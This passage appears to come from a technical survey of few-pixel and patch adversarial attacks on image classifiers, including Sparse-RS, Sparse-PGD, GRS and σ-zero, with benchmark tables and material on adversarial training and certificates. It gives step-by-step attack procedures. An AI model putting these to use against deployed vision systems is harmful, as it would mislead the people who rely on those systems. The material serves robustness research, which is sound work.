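In 2019, Croce and Hein tested CornerSearch and PGD0 on five CIFAR-10 models, letting each attack change ten pixels. CornerSearch reduced accuracy further on all five. On an L2-trained model, for example, accuracy fell to 13.8% under CornerSearch and 25.4% under PGD0. On MNIST, with 15 pixels, PGD0 was the stronger attack on three of five models, but it left an L∞-trained model with 60.0% accuracy, while CornerSearch reduced that model's accuracy to zero. Tramèr and Boneh found threshold filters with zero gradient in an L∞-trained MNIST network, which would explain PGD0's failure.

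### How Sparse-RS searches

Sparse-RS also recolours pixels with corners of the colour cube, but it tests whole sets of pixels from the start. It uses only the classifier's scores and works as follows:

1. Pick a set M of k pixels at random and give each one a random corner colour.
2. Take a few random pixels out of M and restore their original colours. Add the same number of random pixels from outside M, each with a random corner colour. The other pixels in M keep the colours they have.
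3. Run the classifier on the new image and compute the margin loss, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score. If it is negative, the attack has succeeded.
4. If the margin loss is lower than the best so far, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back to the previous one. Return to step 2 until the attack succeeds or runs out of queries.

Random search only proposes candidates that satisfy the pixel limit, so it needs no projection. It also applies the full change to a new pixel at once and measures its effect in combination with the other pixels. However, many proposals fail, and each one uses a query.

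The number of pixels swapped in step 2 shrinks over the run, much as a gradient attack reduces its step size. With 50 pixels and 10,000 queries on ImageNet, the search begins by swapping 15% of M, or about eight pixels. This falls to four after 50 queries and to one after 4,000. When Croce and colleagues kept the fraction constant instead, large fractions lowered the success rate, while small ones kept it high but used more queries. The choice of random seed has little effect on the result. Over ten runs with different seeds on one ImageNet network, the success rate averaged 97.4% with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. The same framework can optimise adversarial patches if the proposals move and repaint a patch instead of swapping pixels.

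### Tests with 50 and 24 pixels

Croce and colleagues tested the attack on two ordinary ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 500 images of 50,176 pixels each. The attacker could change 50 pixels in each image, about 0.1% of the total. They report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy.

| Attack | Uses | VGG | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-CE | gradients | 42.6% | 39.6% |
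| PGD0 | gradients | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| PGD0, estimated gradients | scores | 61.4% | 51.8% |
| CornerSearch (100 images) | scores | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| Sparse-RS | scores | 98.2% | 95.8% |

Robust error includes images that a network misclassifies without any attack, here roughly a quarter of the total. Among the images that VGG initially classified correctly, Sparse-RS fooled it on 97.6% and PGD0 on about 83%, the latter inferred from the table. JSMA-CE repeatedly takes the pixel with the largest gradient and sets its colour values to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign. Its poor result supports the view that gradient size is a bad guide to which pixels are worth changing fully.

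Sparse-RS was limited to 10,000 queries, while CornerSearch used about 600,000, including 401,408 to test single pixels. PGD0 ran for 2,000 iterations, each with a forward and a backward pass, so its maximum computation was lower than that of Sparse-RS. But Sparse-RS stops as soon as it succeeds, and on VGG it needed a median of 88 queries. When allowed to change 150 pixels, it fooled both networks on every image they had classified correctly before the attack, with medians of 25 and 49 queries.

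The CIFAR-10 tests used adversarially trained models and let the attacker change 24 pixels. On an L2-trained model, robust error was 68.7% under PGD0, 59.3% under CornerSearch and 85.7% under Sparse-RS. On the L1-trained model from *Mind the Box*, the same attacks gave 72.7%, 64.9% and 81.0%. PGD0 alone would have put the L2-trained model's robust accuracy at 31.3%, more than twice the 14.3% measured with Sparse-RS.

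These pixel tests don't include the strongest gradient attacks of the time. Croce and colleagues ran FMN and a proximal-gradient attack called PDPGD only under the other L0 limit, which counts single colour values. The gap was narrower there: with 50 values on ImageNet, PDPGD reached robust errors of 89.6% on VGG and 87.2% on ResNet-50, compared with 92.8% and 88.8% for Sparse-RS. With 24 values on the L2-trained CIFAR-10 model, Sparse-RS still had a large lead, at 63.4% against 52.9% for FMN.

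Sparse-RS did worse than a gradient attack in one comparison, a targeted attack, in which the classifier must assign the image to a particular wrong class. With 150 colour values to change on ResNet-50, PDPGD succeeded on 94.2% of images and Sparse-RS on 80.0%, even with 100,000 queries. With 150 whole pixels, Sparse-RS succeeded on 95.6% and PGD0 on 67.8%. Random search therefore has no general advantage over gradients in sparse attacks. It does best when many different sets of pixels would work. Requiring a particular target class or reducing the budget leaves fewer such sets.

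### A classifier that is too costly to differentiate

Some models don't give an attacker usable gradients. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced a classifier called ABS, for "analysis by synthesis". It contains ten generative models, one per digit, and classifies an image by which of them can best reproduce it. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random points in the generative model's internal space, takes the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. It predicts the digit with the best fit, after allowing for how unusual the point is. A variant called Binary ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

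An ordinary white-box attack would have to differentiate through this search, which takes too much computation. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give ABS an unfair advantage, and tested it with a wide range of attacks that don't need its exact gradients. They designed one around the structure of ABS, but used it to measure L2 robustness. For few-pixel changes, they used two attacks, random salt-and-pepper noise and their own Pointwise Attack. The Pointwise Attack adds noise until the classifier makes a mistake, then resets changed pixels one at a time as long as the mistake persists. It stops when resetting any remaining changed pixel would correct the mistake.

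When attacks could change at most 12 of the 784 pixels, ABS and Binary ABS looked far more robust than the other models Schott and colleagues tested. ABS kept 78% accuracy and Binary ABS 82%, while an ordinary network kept 19% and the best-known L∞-trained defence 0%. The researchers released the trained models and invited others to attack them.

Croce and colleagues did so with 100 test images. They gave CornerSearch 50,000 queries and Sparse-RS five runs of 10,000.

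| Attack | Robust error, ABS | Robust error, Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise Attack, as listed by Croce and colleagues | 31% | 23% |
| CornerSearch | 29% | 28% |
| Sparse-RS | 55% | 51% |

The first row doesn't match its stated source. Croce and colleagues took those figures from Schott and colleagues, who report accuracies of 78% and 82%, or errors of 22% and 18%. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also gives 78% and 82%. The conclusion is the same with either set of numbers, because Sparse-RS raised the error on ABS by at least 24 points and sampling error on 100 images is about five.

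The Pointwise Attack probably did poorly because it can only remove changes. It stops once every remaining changed pixel is necessary, even if a different, smaller set of pixels would also have worked. Sparse-RS can exchange pixels, and it uses the model's scores to measure how close each attempt came, whereas the Pointwise Attack uses only whether the label changed. CornerSearch uses the scores too but hardly improved on the Pointwise Attack, so access to scores can't be the whole explanation. *RobustBench* excludes models like ABS, which solve an optimisation problem for every input, but this result shows that a strong black-box attack can still test them usefully.

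### How many queries the search needs

A few hundred random swaps are often enough for an attack to succeed, even though an ImageNet image has 150,528 colour values. To explain this, Croce and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which the classifier is linear and each of the input's d entries is 0 or 1. Flipping entry i then always changes the margin loss by the same amount, w_i, so the best attack flips the k entries with the lowest w_i. A black-box attacker doesn't know these weights, and estimating all of them takes about d queries.

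The attacker can save queries by settling for any k of the m lowest entries. Suppose the search swaps one entry at a time and i of its k entries are already among the m lowest. A random swap raises this number to i + 1 if it removes one of the k − i other entries and adds one of the m − i low entries not yet in the set. The probability of this is

(k − i)/k × (m − i)/(d − k).

Such a swap always lowers the margin loss, so the search accepts it. It never accepts the reverse, which would raise the loss. Adding up the expected waiting times for i = 0 to k − 1 and bounding the sum gives

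expected queries < (d − k) · k · (ln k + 2)/(m − k).

For d = 150,528, k = 50 and m = 5,000, this is 150,478 × 50 × 5.91/4,950, or about 9,000 queries, compared with about 150,000 to estimate every weight. The exact sum is lower, at about 6,800. Progress slows as the search continues, from an average of about 30 queries for the first low entry to about 1,500 for the last.

Random search needs fewer queries only because the attacker accepts an approximate answer. If the attacker must find the 50 lowest entries, so that m = k, the expected number of queries rises to about 12 million, far more than estimating every weight would take. The number of queries also depends on the budget k, which counts single colour values, three per pixel. The 50-pixel ImageNet test therefore corresponds to k = 150, for which the bound with the same m is about 33,000.

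Croce and colleagues state that the analysis doesn't apply directly to neural networks. Most modern networks are piecewise linear, so the analysis holds approximately in a small enough neighbourhood of the image, but moving pixels to the corners of the colour cube can easily take the image outside that neighbourhood. In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel also depends on which others have changed. Changing 50 entries from the best 5,000 may also not be enough to change the decision.

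The bound also compares random search only with a black-box attacker who estimates weights one by one, not with PGD0. On a linear model, the only case the proof covers, a white-box attacker can get all the weights from a single backward pass and immediately choose the best k entries, so gradient attacks easily beat random search. The proof explains why random search can need few queries, but the evidence that it can beat gradient attacks on deep networks comes from the experiments.

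### Later black-box attacks

Later score-based attacks are designed to guess better than uniform random swaps. BruSLeAttack, by Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024), takes its replacement colours from a synthetic image, so it only has to search for which pixels to change, which it does with a Bayesian method. On ImageNet, it had a higher success rate than Sparse-RS at budgets of up to 10,000 queries. *GreedyPixel* (2025), which selects pixels greedily, uses BruSLeAttack as its baseline when pixel changes can be any size.

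*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still treats BruSLeAttack as the state of the art among score-based sparse attacks. The paper proposes a defence that multiplies the model's scores by a random factor. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 10 and 30 pixels, it resisted BruSLeAttack better than other randomised defences. This kind of noise disrupts any search that compares the scores of successive candidates, including Sparse-RS. But the scaling never changes the predicted class, so an evaluator with full access can switch it off, attack the underlying model and obtain images that also fool the defended one. The defence may therefore protect a deployed service from outsiders without making the classifier more robust to white-box attacks.

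Decision-based attacks avoid the problem because they use only the predicted label. They usually start with a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and then restore as much of the original as they can. The Pointwise Attack and SparseEvo, an evolutionary method from *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (2022), both work this way. *SegPAR* (2026) extends the approach from classification to semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image, and reports results competitive with white-box sparse attacks. Other researchers craft the perturbation on a different model, which requires no queries to the target. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) develops this method.

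The newest decision-based attack on classifiers is RLGPA, by Zhou, He and colleagues (2026). It restores colour values in groups, using one query per group, and undoes any restoration that makes the model correct again. Large groups save queries while most changes are unnecessary, but later they nearly always contain a necessary change. RLGPA therefore sizes its groups in proportion to the number of values still changed and rebuilds them after at most 32 queries. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning as the attack moves from image to image, chooses the group size and the order in which to test the groups.

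Rebuilding the groups matters much more than the learned choices. In targeted attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, the full method needed a median of 24.5 changed values, compared with 128 when the groups stayed fixed. Replacing the learned choices with one fixed rule, which favours groups whose values the attack had successfully restored before, gave a median of 25.5, not significantly different from the full method.

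Zhou and colleagues compared RLGPA with older decision-based attacks and, for reference, with two gradient attacks, PGD0 and the newer σ-zero. They left out Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack because those attacks use scores, which reveal more than labels. The attacks in the table are untargeted, and those that see only labels could make up to 500 queries on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet. The ImageNet columns give the share of images on which each attack fooled the model by changing at most 0.1% of the colour values, about 150.

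| Attack | Uses | CIFAR-10, median values changed | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise Attack | label | 18 | – | – |
| SparseEvo | label | 66 | 21.5% | 30.0% |
| RLGPA | label | 8 | 89.0% | 63.0% |
| PGD0 | gradients | 21 | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| σ-zero | gradients | 4 | 100% | 100% |

RLGPA beat PGD0 in all three columns using only labels. But σ-zero, which uses gradients like PGD0, needed half as many changes as RLGPA on CIFAR-10 and fooled both ImageNet networks on every image. This suggests that PGD0's main weakness was how it chose pixels.

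## What must an attack ensemble for few-pixel changes contain?

PGD0 tends to keep the pixels it picks first, even when others would work better. Sparse-PGD, a gradient attack by Zhong and Liu, avoids this by keeping a running score for every pixel, including those it isn't currently changing. It beats PGD0 on adversarially trained models, usually by a wide margin. On some models, though, random search finds several times as many adversarial examples as Sparse-PGD. Zhong and Liu therefore combined the two in an ensemble called Sparse-AutoAttack, now the standard test of few-pixel robustness.

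### How Sparse-PGD chooses pixels

Sparse-PGD writes the perturbation as a product,

δ = p ⊙ m,

where p stores a colour change for every pixel, m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel the attack currently changes and a 0 for every other pixel, and ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. At most k mask entries may be 1. Each entry covers all three colour values of its pixel, so the budget counts pixels.

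The colours are the easy part to optimise because their only constraint is that every value must stay between 0 and 1. This is a box constraint, as in L∞ attacks, so Sparse-PGD moves each value by 0.25 in the direction of its gradient's sign and clips the result.

The mask is harder, because a gradient step can't move an entry part of the way from 0 to 1. Sparse-PGD gives each pixel a continuous score, updates the scores by gradient ascent, and sets the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores. The gradient for the score of pixel i is

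(g_i · p_i) × s′(score_i),

where g_i is the gradient of the loss at that pixel, p_i is the stored colour change, and s′ is the slope of the sigmoid function, which maps any score to a number between 0 and 1. The first factor estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack applied the stored colour change. The attack can compute it for pixels outside the mask as well, so their scores can build up over many iterations. An exact derivative would also have to include the cut-off at the k highest scores, but Zhong and Liu leave it out because it isn't always differentiable.

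Suppose an image has four pixels, k is 2, and the scores are (0.9, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2). The mask is then (1, 1, 0, 0). If a step changes the scores to (0.88, 0.39, 0.36, −0.1), the mask stays the same because the first two pixels still have the highest scores, but the third pixel's higher score carries over to the next step. If that step raises the third score to 0.42 and leaves the second at 0.39, the mask becomes (1, 0, 1, 0). PGD0 would have discarded the third pixel's gain after the first step.

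The attack has two versions, which update the stored colours differently. The projected version multiplies the gradient by the mask, so in the example only the colours of the first two pixels change. The unprojected version multiplies the gradient by the sigmoid of the scores, here about (0.71, 0.60, 0.57, 0.45). Only the sign of the result matters, so the colours of all four pixels move by a full step, and the third pixel has a prepared colour when it enters the mask. Until then, however, the image shows that pixel's original colour, so the gradient describes small changes from the original and may be wrong about the stored colour. Zhong and Liu found the two versions complementary, and describe the projected gradient as better at refining a set of pixels and the unprojected one as better at exploring new ones.

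Small score changes often leave the mask unchanged, so the attack can get stuck on one set of pixels. If the mask hasn't changed for three iterations and the attack hasn't succeeded, Sparse-PGD replaces all the scores with random ones.

Zhong and Liu added these components one at a time to an attack with a 20-pixel budget on a CIFAR-10 model trained with Fast-EG-ℓ1. PGD0 without restarts left 49.4% robust accuracy. Splitting the perturbation into colours and a mask, without continuous scores, weakened the attack, raising robust accuracy to 58.0%. Adding the scores lowered it to 33.9%, so the split helps only because it allows the attack to keep scores. Adding random restarts then cut robust accuracy by nearly half, to 18.1%.

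### What went into Sparse-AutoAttack

Sparse-AutoAttack runs unprojected Sparse-PGD, then projected Sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, for 10,000 iterations each. As in AutoAttack, each attack receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The design also has a version for patches.

Zhong and Liu tested the components that made AutoAttack strong and dropped most of them. Adaptive step sizes, momentum and the DLR loss didn't improve the attack, so Sparse-PGD uses fixed steps and cross-entropy. They also left out targeted runs, because a longer untargeted run was stronger for the same number of backward passes. These choices suit the models they tested, but cross-entropy could fail on a model with very large scores.

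The next table gives robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set when an attack can change up to 20 pixels. Zhong and Liu trained the last two models adversarially with Sparse-PGD. sAT is the plain version, and sTRADES uses the TRADES loss, which balances accuracy on unaltered images against stable predictions under attack.

| Model | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
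|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (L∞) | 25.2% | 9.0% | 15.6% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Sehwag and colleagues (L2) | 17.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 4.9% |
| Trained with L1-APGD | 39.8% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Trained with PGD0 and TRADES | 61.1% | 27.3% | 37.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| sAT | 78.0% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sTRADES | 86.1% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Neither gradient attacks nor random search would be enough alone. On the L1-trained model, projected Sparse-PGD is stronger, leaving 17.9% of images correctly classified, compared with 25.0% for random search. On sTRADES, random search is stronger, leaving 61.8%, compared with 81.7% for the better gradient run. Since sTRADES classifies 89.8% of unaltered images correctly, a purely white-box evaluation would have made it look almost unaffected by the attack.

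An evaluator who relies on the attack used in training can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. The model trained with PGD0 keeps 61.1% accuracy under PGD0 but 4.5% under the ensemble. Training made it robust to the perturbations that PGD0 finds and to very little else, much like the L1 models trained with SLIDE.

The ensemble is weak on sAT and sTRADES, the two most robust models in the table. Adding the two gradient runs to Sparse-RS lowers their scores by at most 0.1 points, so these scores depend almost entirely on Sparse-RS. Zhong and Liu report that Sparse-RS was still improving when it reached its limit of 10,000 queries.

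### Using the gradient only for proposals

In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* showed that the ensemble had missed many adversarial examples. The paper introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), a single attack that uses the gradient to guide which changes it tries. Like Sparse-RS, it accepts a change only if the loss improves, which keeps it reliable.

Sparse-RS is reliable because it keeps a change only if the loss improves, whereas Sparse-PGD moves to its next candidate regardless. In the paper's simplified example, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attack may change 20, and it succeeds once 10 of the changed pixels are helpful. If the gradient carries no information about which pixels help, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while a search that makes random single swaps and keeps only improvements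 needs about 300 steps.

The gradient can be uninformative because its prediction for a complete change of a pixel's colour can be wrong by up to 3λ/2. Here 3 is the number of colour channels, and λ measures how quickly the gradient varies as the pixel's colour changes. If λ is large, the error can exceed the predicted gain.

The paper compared the gradient's ranking of candidate pixels with the true effect of adding each one, partway through a search. The rank correlation was 0.28 for the L∞-trained model by Gowal and colleagues, −0.17 for sTRADES and −0.24 for sAT, so for the last two models the gradient's ranking was slightly worse than a random one. This accounts for much of Sparse-PGD's failure on those two models, especially as they were trained against Sparse-PGD.

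GRS starts with k random pixels. At each step, it chooses some to restore and the same number of new ones to change. It chooses randomly but favours pixels that look promising according to the gradient. This preference is stronger for pixels to restore than for new ones, because the gradient is often a better guide to which pixels to restore. Each new pixel gets colour values of 0 or 1 according to the gradient's signs. The attack then runs the classifier and keeps the new set only if the margin loss has fallen. Until it accepts a change, it avoids proposing the same pixels again.

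The acceptance rule matters most. On sTRADES, GRS left 58.0% robust accuracy, while a variant that accepted every candidate left 87.2%. On the other four CIFAR-10 settings in the same test, that variant left 11.5 to 21.5 points more than GRS.

The next table compares GRS with Sparse-AutoAttack on separate sets of 1,000 or 2,000 images per model. The attacks may change up to 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on the ImageNet model, a vision transformer called XCiT.

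| Model | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues (L∞) | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| Cui and colleagues (L∞) | 5.6% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Sehwag and colleagues (L2) | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| sAT | 35.2% | 34.8% | 31.9% |
| sTRADES | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| XCiT, ImageNet (L∞) | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |

Across 18 main settings, GRS was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble on eight, and on 17 it was either better or within one point. The exception was the L2-trained model by Sehwag and colleagues, where GRS missed images that the ensemble broke. GRS also takes less computation. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, 10,000 iterations of GRS take 30,000 passes per image, while the ensemble takes up to 70,000. Over all the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed, so an evaluator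 with enough compute should run both.

More computation lowers the estimates further. An earlier variant of GRS, run for 23,000 steps to match the ensemble's computation, reduced sTRADES's robust accuracy to 55.3%, about six points lower than the ensemble did. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* leaves open why GRS does well on this model. The gradient's rankings are misleading there and it chooses colours no better than chance, yet removing it from the proposals weakens the attack.

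### σ-zero and the smallest successful change

*σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a minimum-norm L0 attack that uses gradients throughout. The attack starts from dense perturbations and gradually makes them sparser, instead of changing k pixels from the start.

The number of changed values jumps from one whole number to the next, so it has no useful gradient. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth stand-in,

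δ_1²/(δ_1² + σ) + δ_2²/(δ_2² + σ) + … + δ_d²/(δ_d² + σ),

where δ_i is the change to colour value i and σ is normally 0.001. A change of 0.5 then counts as 0.996, and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack minimises this sum, divided by d, plus a loss that is positive while the classifier is still right and zero once it is wrong. While the image is correctly classified, the loss pushes it towards a mistake. After that, only the count is left to reduce, until the image becomes correct again and the loss returns.

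The smooth count alone leaves thousands of tiny changes, so σ-zero sets every change below a threshold to zero at each iteration. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises slightly whenever the image is misclassified, which forces the perturbation to become sparser, and falls slightly whenever the image is classified correctly. The attack returns the sparsest successful perturbation it finds. In tests on two robust CIFAR-10 models, the full method changed a median of 32 colour values on one and 20 on the other, while versions without the threshold changed more than 3,000 of the image's 3,072 values.

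Cinà and colleagues count changed colour values, not pixels, so their budget of 24 allows much less change than 24 pixels would. With this budget and 1,000 iterations, σ-zero reduced the robust accuracy of Carmon and colleagues' L∞-trained model to 22.9%. Sparse-RS reduced it to 27.5% with 2,000 queries, and the two Sparse-PGD versions reduced it to about 34%. σ-zero was the strongest attack in 17 of the 18 such comparisons in the main experiments.

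Part of that lead comes from the short runs. When all the attacks ran five times as long, Sparse-RS left the same model with 17.1% accuracy and σ-zero left it with 19.1%. Sparse-AutoAttack gives Sparse-RS 10,000 queries, as in these longer runs, so σ-zero's lead in short runs doesn't show that it could replace random search in the ensemble.

The settings of σ-zero matter a great deal on L0-trained models. Cinà and colleagues tested two models from Zhong and Liu's group. The first is probably sTRADES, because sAT misclassifies more images without any attack than this model did under the weakest attacks. The second is probably sAT. The table shows robust accuracy with budgets of 24 and 50 colour values. The softened version of σ-zero uses σ = 1 and a starting threshold of 0.1.

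| Attack | First model, 24 values | First model, 50 values | Second model, 24 values | Second model, 50 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 86.4% | 82.9% | 75.5% | 65.6% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 84.1% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 73.4% |
| Sparse-RS, 2,000 queries | 71.9% | 58.1% | 48.4% | 28.7% |
| FMN | 60.4% | 25.3% | 51.7% | 21.8% |
| σ-zero, default | 87.6% | 84.1% | 81.5% | 78.7% |
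| σ-zero, softened | 55.2% | 15.0% | 45.4% | 9.9% |

With default settings, σ-zero is the weakest attack in the table. Changing two settings makes it the strongest by a wide margin, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the attack needs no time-consuming tuning. With σ = 1, the stand-in approximates a count less well, since a change of 0.5 counts as only 0.2. But its slope is much gentler, and the lower threshold removes fewer small changes in the early steps.

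These results also suggest that gradients can be useful on L0-trained models. FMN and softened σ-zero both use gradients, and both beat Sparse-RS at 50 values. This is probably because they can approach a solution through many small changes, for which gradients are more accurate, and reduce the number of changes later. Sparse-PGD and GRS never change more than k pixels at a time, so they have to make large changes from the start.

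Since 50 colour values lie in at most 50 pixels, the first model's robust accuracy against an attacker who may change 50 pixels is at most 15.0%. This is compatible with the 61.7% that Sparse-AutoAttack reports for sTRADES, which is for 20 pixels, but it suggests adding a softened minimum-norm attack to the ensemble. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested σ-zero at 20 pixels, where it left sTRADES with 85.8%. However, that test used the default settings, and σ-zero was still minimising the number of changed colour values, so its objective didn't favour concentrating the changes in few pixels. Neither paper tried the softened version with a pixel limit.

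### Training against few-pixel attacks

Sparse-RS finds too few adversarial examples in 20 iterations to be useful for adversarial training. Sparse-PGD does better in short runs, which made sAT and sTRADES possible. Zhong and Liu run Sparse-PGD for 20 iterations on each batch of training images and pick the projected or unprojected version at random. They restart the mask after ten unchanged iterations instead of three, because frequent restarts would waste a short run. The training attack may change up to 120 pixels, six times the test budget of 20.

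Even 20 attack iterations add a lot of computation to training, but a single iteration is not enough. With one-step attacks, robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack falls from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT and from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES. Zhong and colleagues explain this by arguing that one-step attacks choose the wrong pixels, and they tested the explanation by scaling the perturbations down. In L∞ training, a model that collapses often resists full-size perturbations but fails on smaller ones in the same direction. Here, a collapsed model classified 77.5% of unaltered images correctly, 90.4% of fully perturbed ones and at least 69.1% at the scales in between. Sparse-AutoAttack still fooled the model on every image. The adversarial examples therefore involved other pixels, so rescaling the one-step perturbations would not have found them.

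The choice of pixels also makes training unstable. After a small update to the model, the most damaging set of pixels may change completely, making the training gradient jump. Zhong and colleagues derive a bound on this jump that grows with the distance between the worst perturbations before and after the update. With their L0 training budget of 120 pixels, or 360 colour values, two perturbations can be √720 ≈ 26.8 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with at most 1 in an L2 ball of radius 0.5.

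Their remedy, Fast-LS-ℓ0, smooths the training loss. It replaces the single correct label with soft labels, which give some probability to other classes, and combines the loss on attacked images with the loss on unaltered ones. It also adds random noise to the training images. Soft labels contribute most to preventing the collapse. Combining the two losses without soft labels left only 2.6% robust accuracy.

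| Training method | Attack steps | Time | Unaltered images | Sparse-RS | Better Sparse-PGD run | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES | 20 | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.8% | 81.7% | 61.7% |
| sTRADES with soft labels and noise | 20 | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 66.1% | 72.2% | 65.5% |
| Fast-LS-ℓ0 | 1 | 50 min | 82.5% | 65.4% | 67.2% | 63.0% |

Fast-LS-ℓ0 has 1.3 points higher robust accuracy than the original sTRADES and takes less than a sixth of the time, but it is about seven points less accurate on unaltered images. Its lead in robust accuracy is smaller than the five points sTRADES lost when GRS was added to the attacks, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* did not test Fast-LS-ℓ0. There is some reason to expect a smaller drop for Fast-LS-ℓ0. Gradient attacks and random search give similar results on it, and together they break more images than either does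 alone, so its score depends less on one unfinished search.

### What certificates can and can't check

A certified bound would show how far accuracy under attack could still fall. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) introduced a way to compute one for few-pixel changes. Its classifier makes many copies of an image, keeps e randomly chosen pixels in each copy and blanks out the rest. A neural network classifies every copy, and the classifier returns the most common answer.

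An attacker who changes k pixels can influence only the copies that keep at least one of them. If the image has d pixels, the share of such copies is

Δ = 1 − C(d − k, e)/C(d, e),

where C(d, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels out of d. The attack can take at most a share Δ of the votes from the winning class and add at most Δ to another class. The answer is therefore safe if the winner leads by more than 2Δ.

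This condition is hard to meet. For a CIFAR-10 image and an attacker who can change 20 pixels, keeping 25 of the 1,024 pixels gives Δ = 0.39, so the winner must lead by 79 percentage points. Keeping 35 pixels pushes Δ above one half, and no lead is large enough. The classifier must therefore recognise any image certified against this attacker from about 3% of its pixels. Keeping more pixels makes the classifier more accurate but lowers the largest number of changes it can certify. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) plots this trade-off on four datasets, including CIFAR-10.

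On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified a median of 8 pixels, so at least half of the test images were provably safe against any change to 8 pixels. The attacks they ran on the same classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels. The true median lies between these figures, and better certificates or stronger attacks could narrow the gap. The attack experiments predate Sparse-RS, which later showed that the robustness of the ABS models on the same dataset had been greatly overestimated. On ImageNet, the median certificate was 16 pixels, compared with 1 for an older method based on random noise.

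*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) derives a tighter guarantee than earlier work and extends it to classifiers that return several likely labels. Ablation certificates have a small chance of being wrong because, in practice, the classifier estimates the vote from a sample of copies. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) compares ablation with another certified classifier, Box-NN, on MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images. It plots certified accuracy at every budget because a median describes only one point on that curve.

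These certificates apply to the voting classifier as a whole, not to an ordinary network that sees the complete image, so they can't provide a lower bound for sTRADES. Its true robust accuracy at 20 pixels could therefore be anywhere below the roughly 55% that remained after the longest GRS run.

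## How is an adversarial patch optimised when both its place and content are free?

A 20 × 20 patch fits on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image in 205 × 205 = 42,025 positions, whereas the same 400 pixels could be scattered in more than 10^1,000 ways. An attack could try every patch position if the patch's colours were fixed. When they are free, it must also choose 400 × 3 = 1,200 colour values, each from 0 to 1. Colours that work in one position may do nothing in another, so the attack has to search for the position and the colours together.

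### Kinds of patch and kinds of test

An attacker makes an image-specific patch for one image and chooses where to put it. A universal patch has to fool the model on images the attacker hasn't seen, usually at random positions. An adversarial frame is a strip a few pixels wide around the edge of the image, so the attacker chooses only its colours. Image-specific patches give the attacker the most freedom, so they are the right choice for estimating worst-case robustness.

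In a digital test, the attack writes colour values straight into the image. In a physical test, someone prints the patch and photographs it, so the patch has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light. Attackers usually prepare for this by averaging the loss over random rotations and scalings during optimisation. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) printed 30 patches made to fool object detectors, which locate and label objects in an image. The patches weakened with distance and in brighter light. As the camera moved back to nine metres, the detectors' average precision on people, which falls when they miss someone, rose from about 60% to 85%. The classifier results below all come from digital tests.

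### LOAP moves the patch uphill

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) introduced LOAP, a white-box attack, in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*. It works as follows:

1. Fill a square with random colours and place it on the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, move each colour value in the square by a fixed step in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1.
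3. Shift the square and its colours a few pixels up, down, left and right, and compute the loss in each of the four new positions.
4. Move to the position that raises the loss most, or stay put if none does. Return to step 2.

Step 3 takes four extra forward passes per round, or fewer if it tests only one random direction. In both versions, the patch moves only if a short shift immediately raises the loss, so it can get stuck in a poor part of the image. Restarting from new positions helps.

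Rao and colleagues tested 8 × 8 patches on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They kept the patch out of the central 10 × 10 pixels so that it wouldn't hide the object, which left 336 possible positions. Each attack ran 33 times per image and counted as successful if any run succeeded. The table gives robust accuracy for models trained normally and for models adversarially trained with patches.

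| Training | CIFAR-10, fixed position | CIFAR-10, random positions | CIFAR-10, LOAP | Signs, fixed position | Signs, random positions | Signs, LOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
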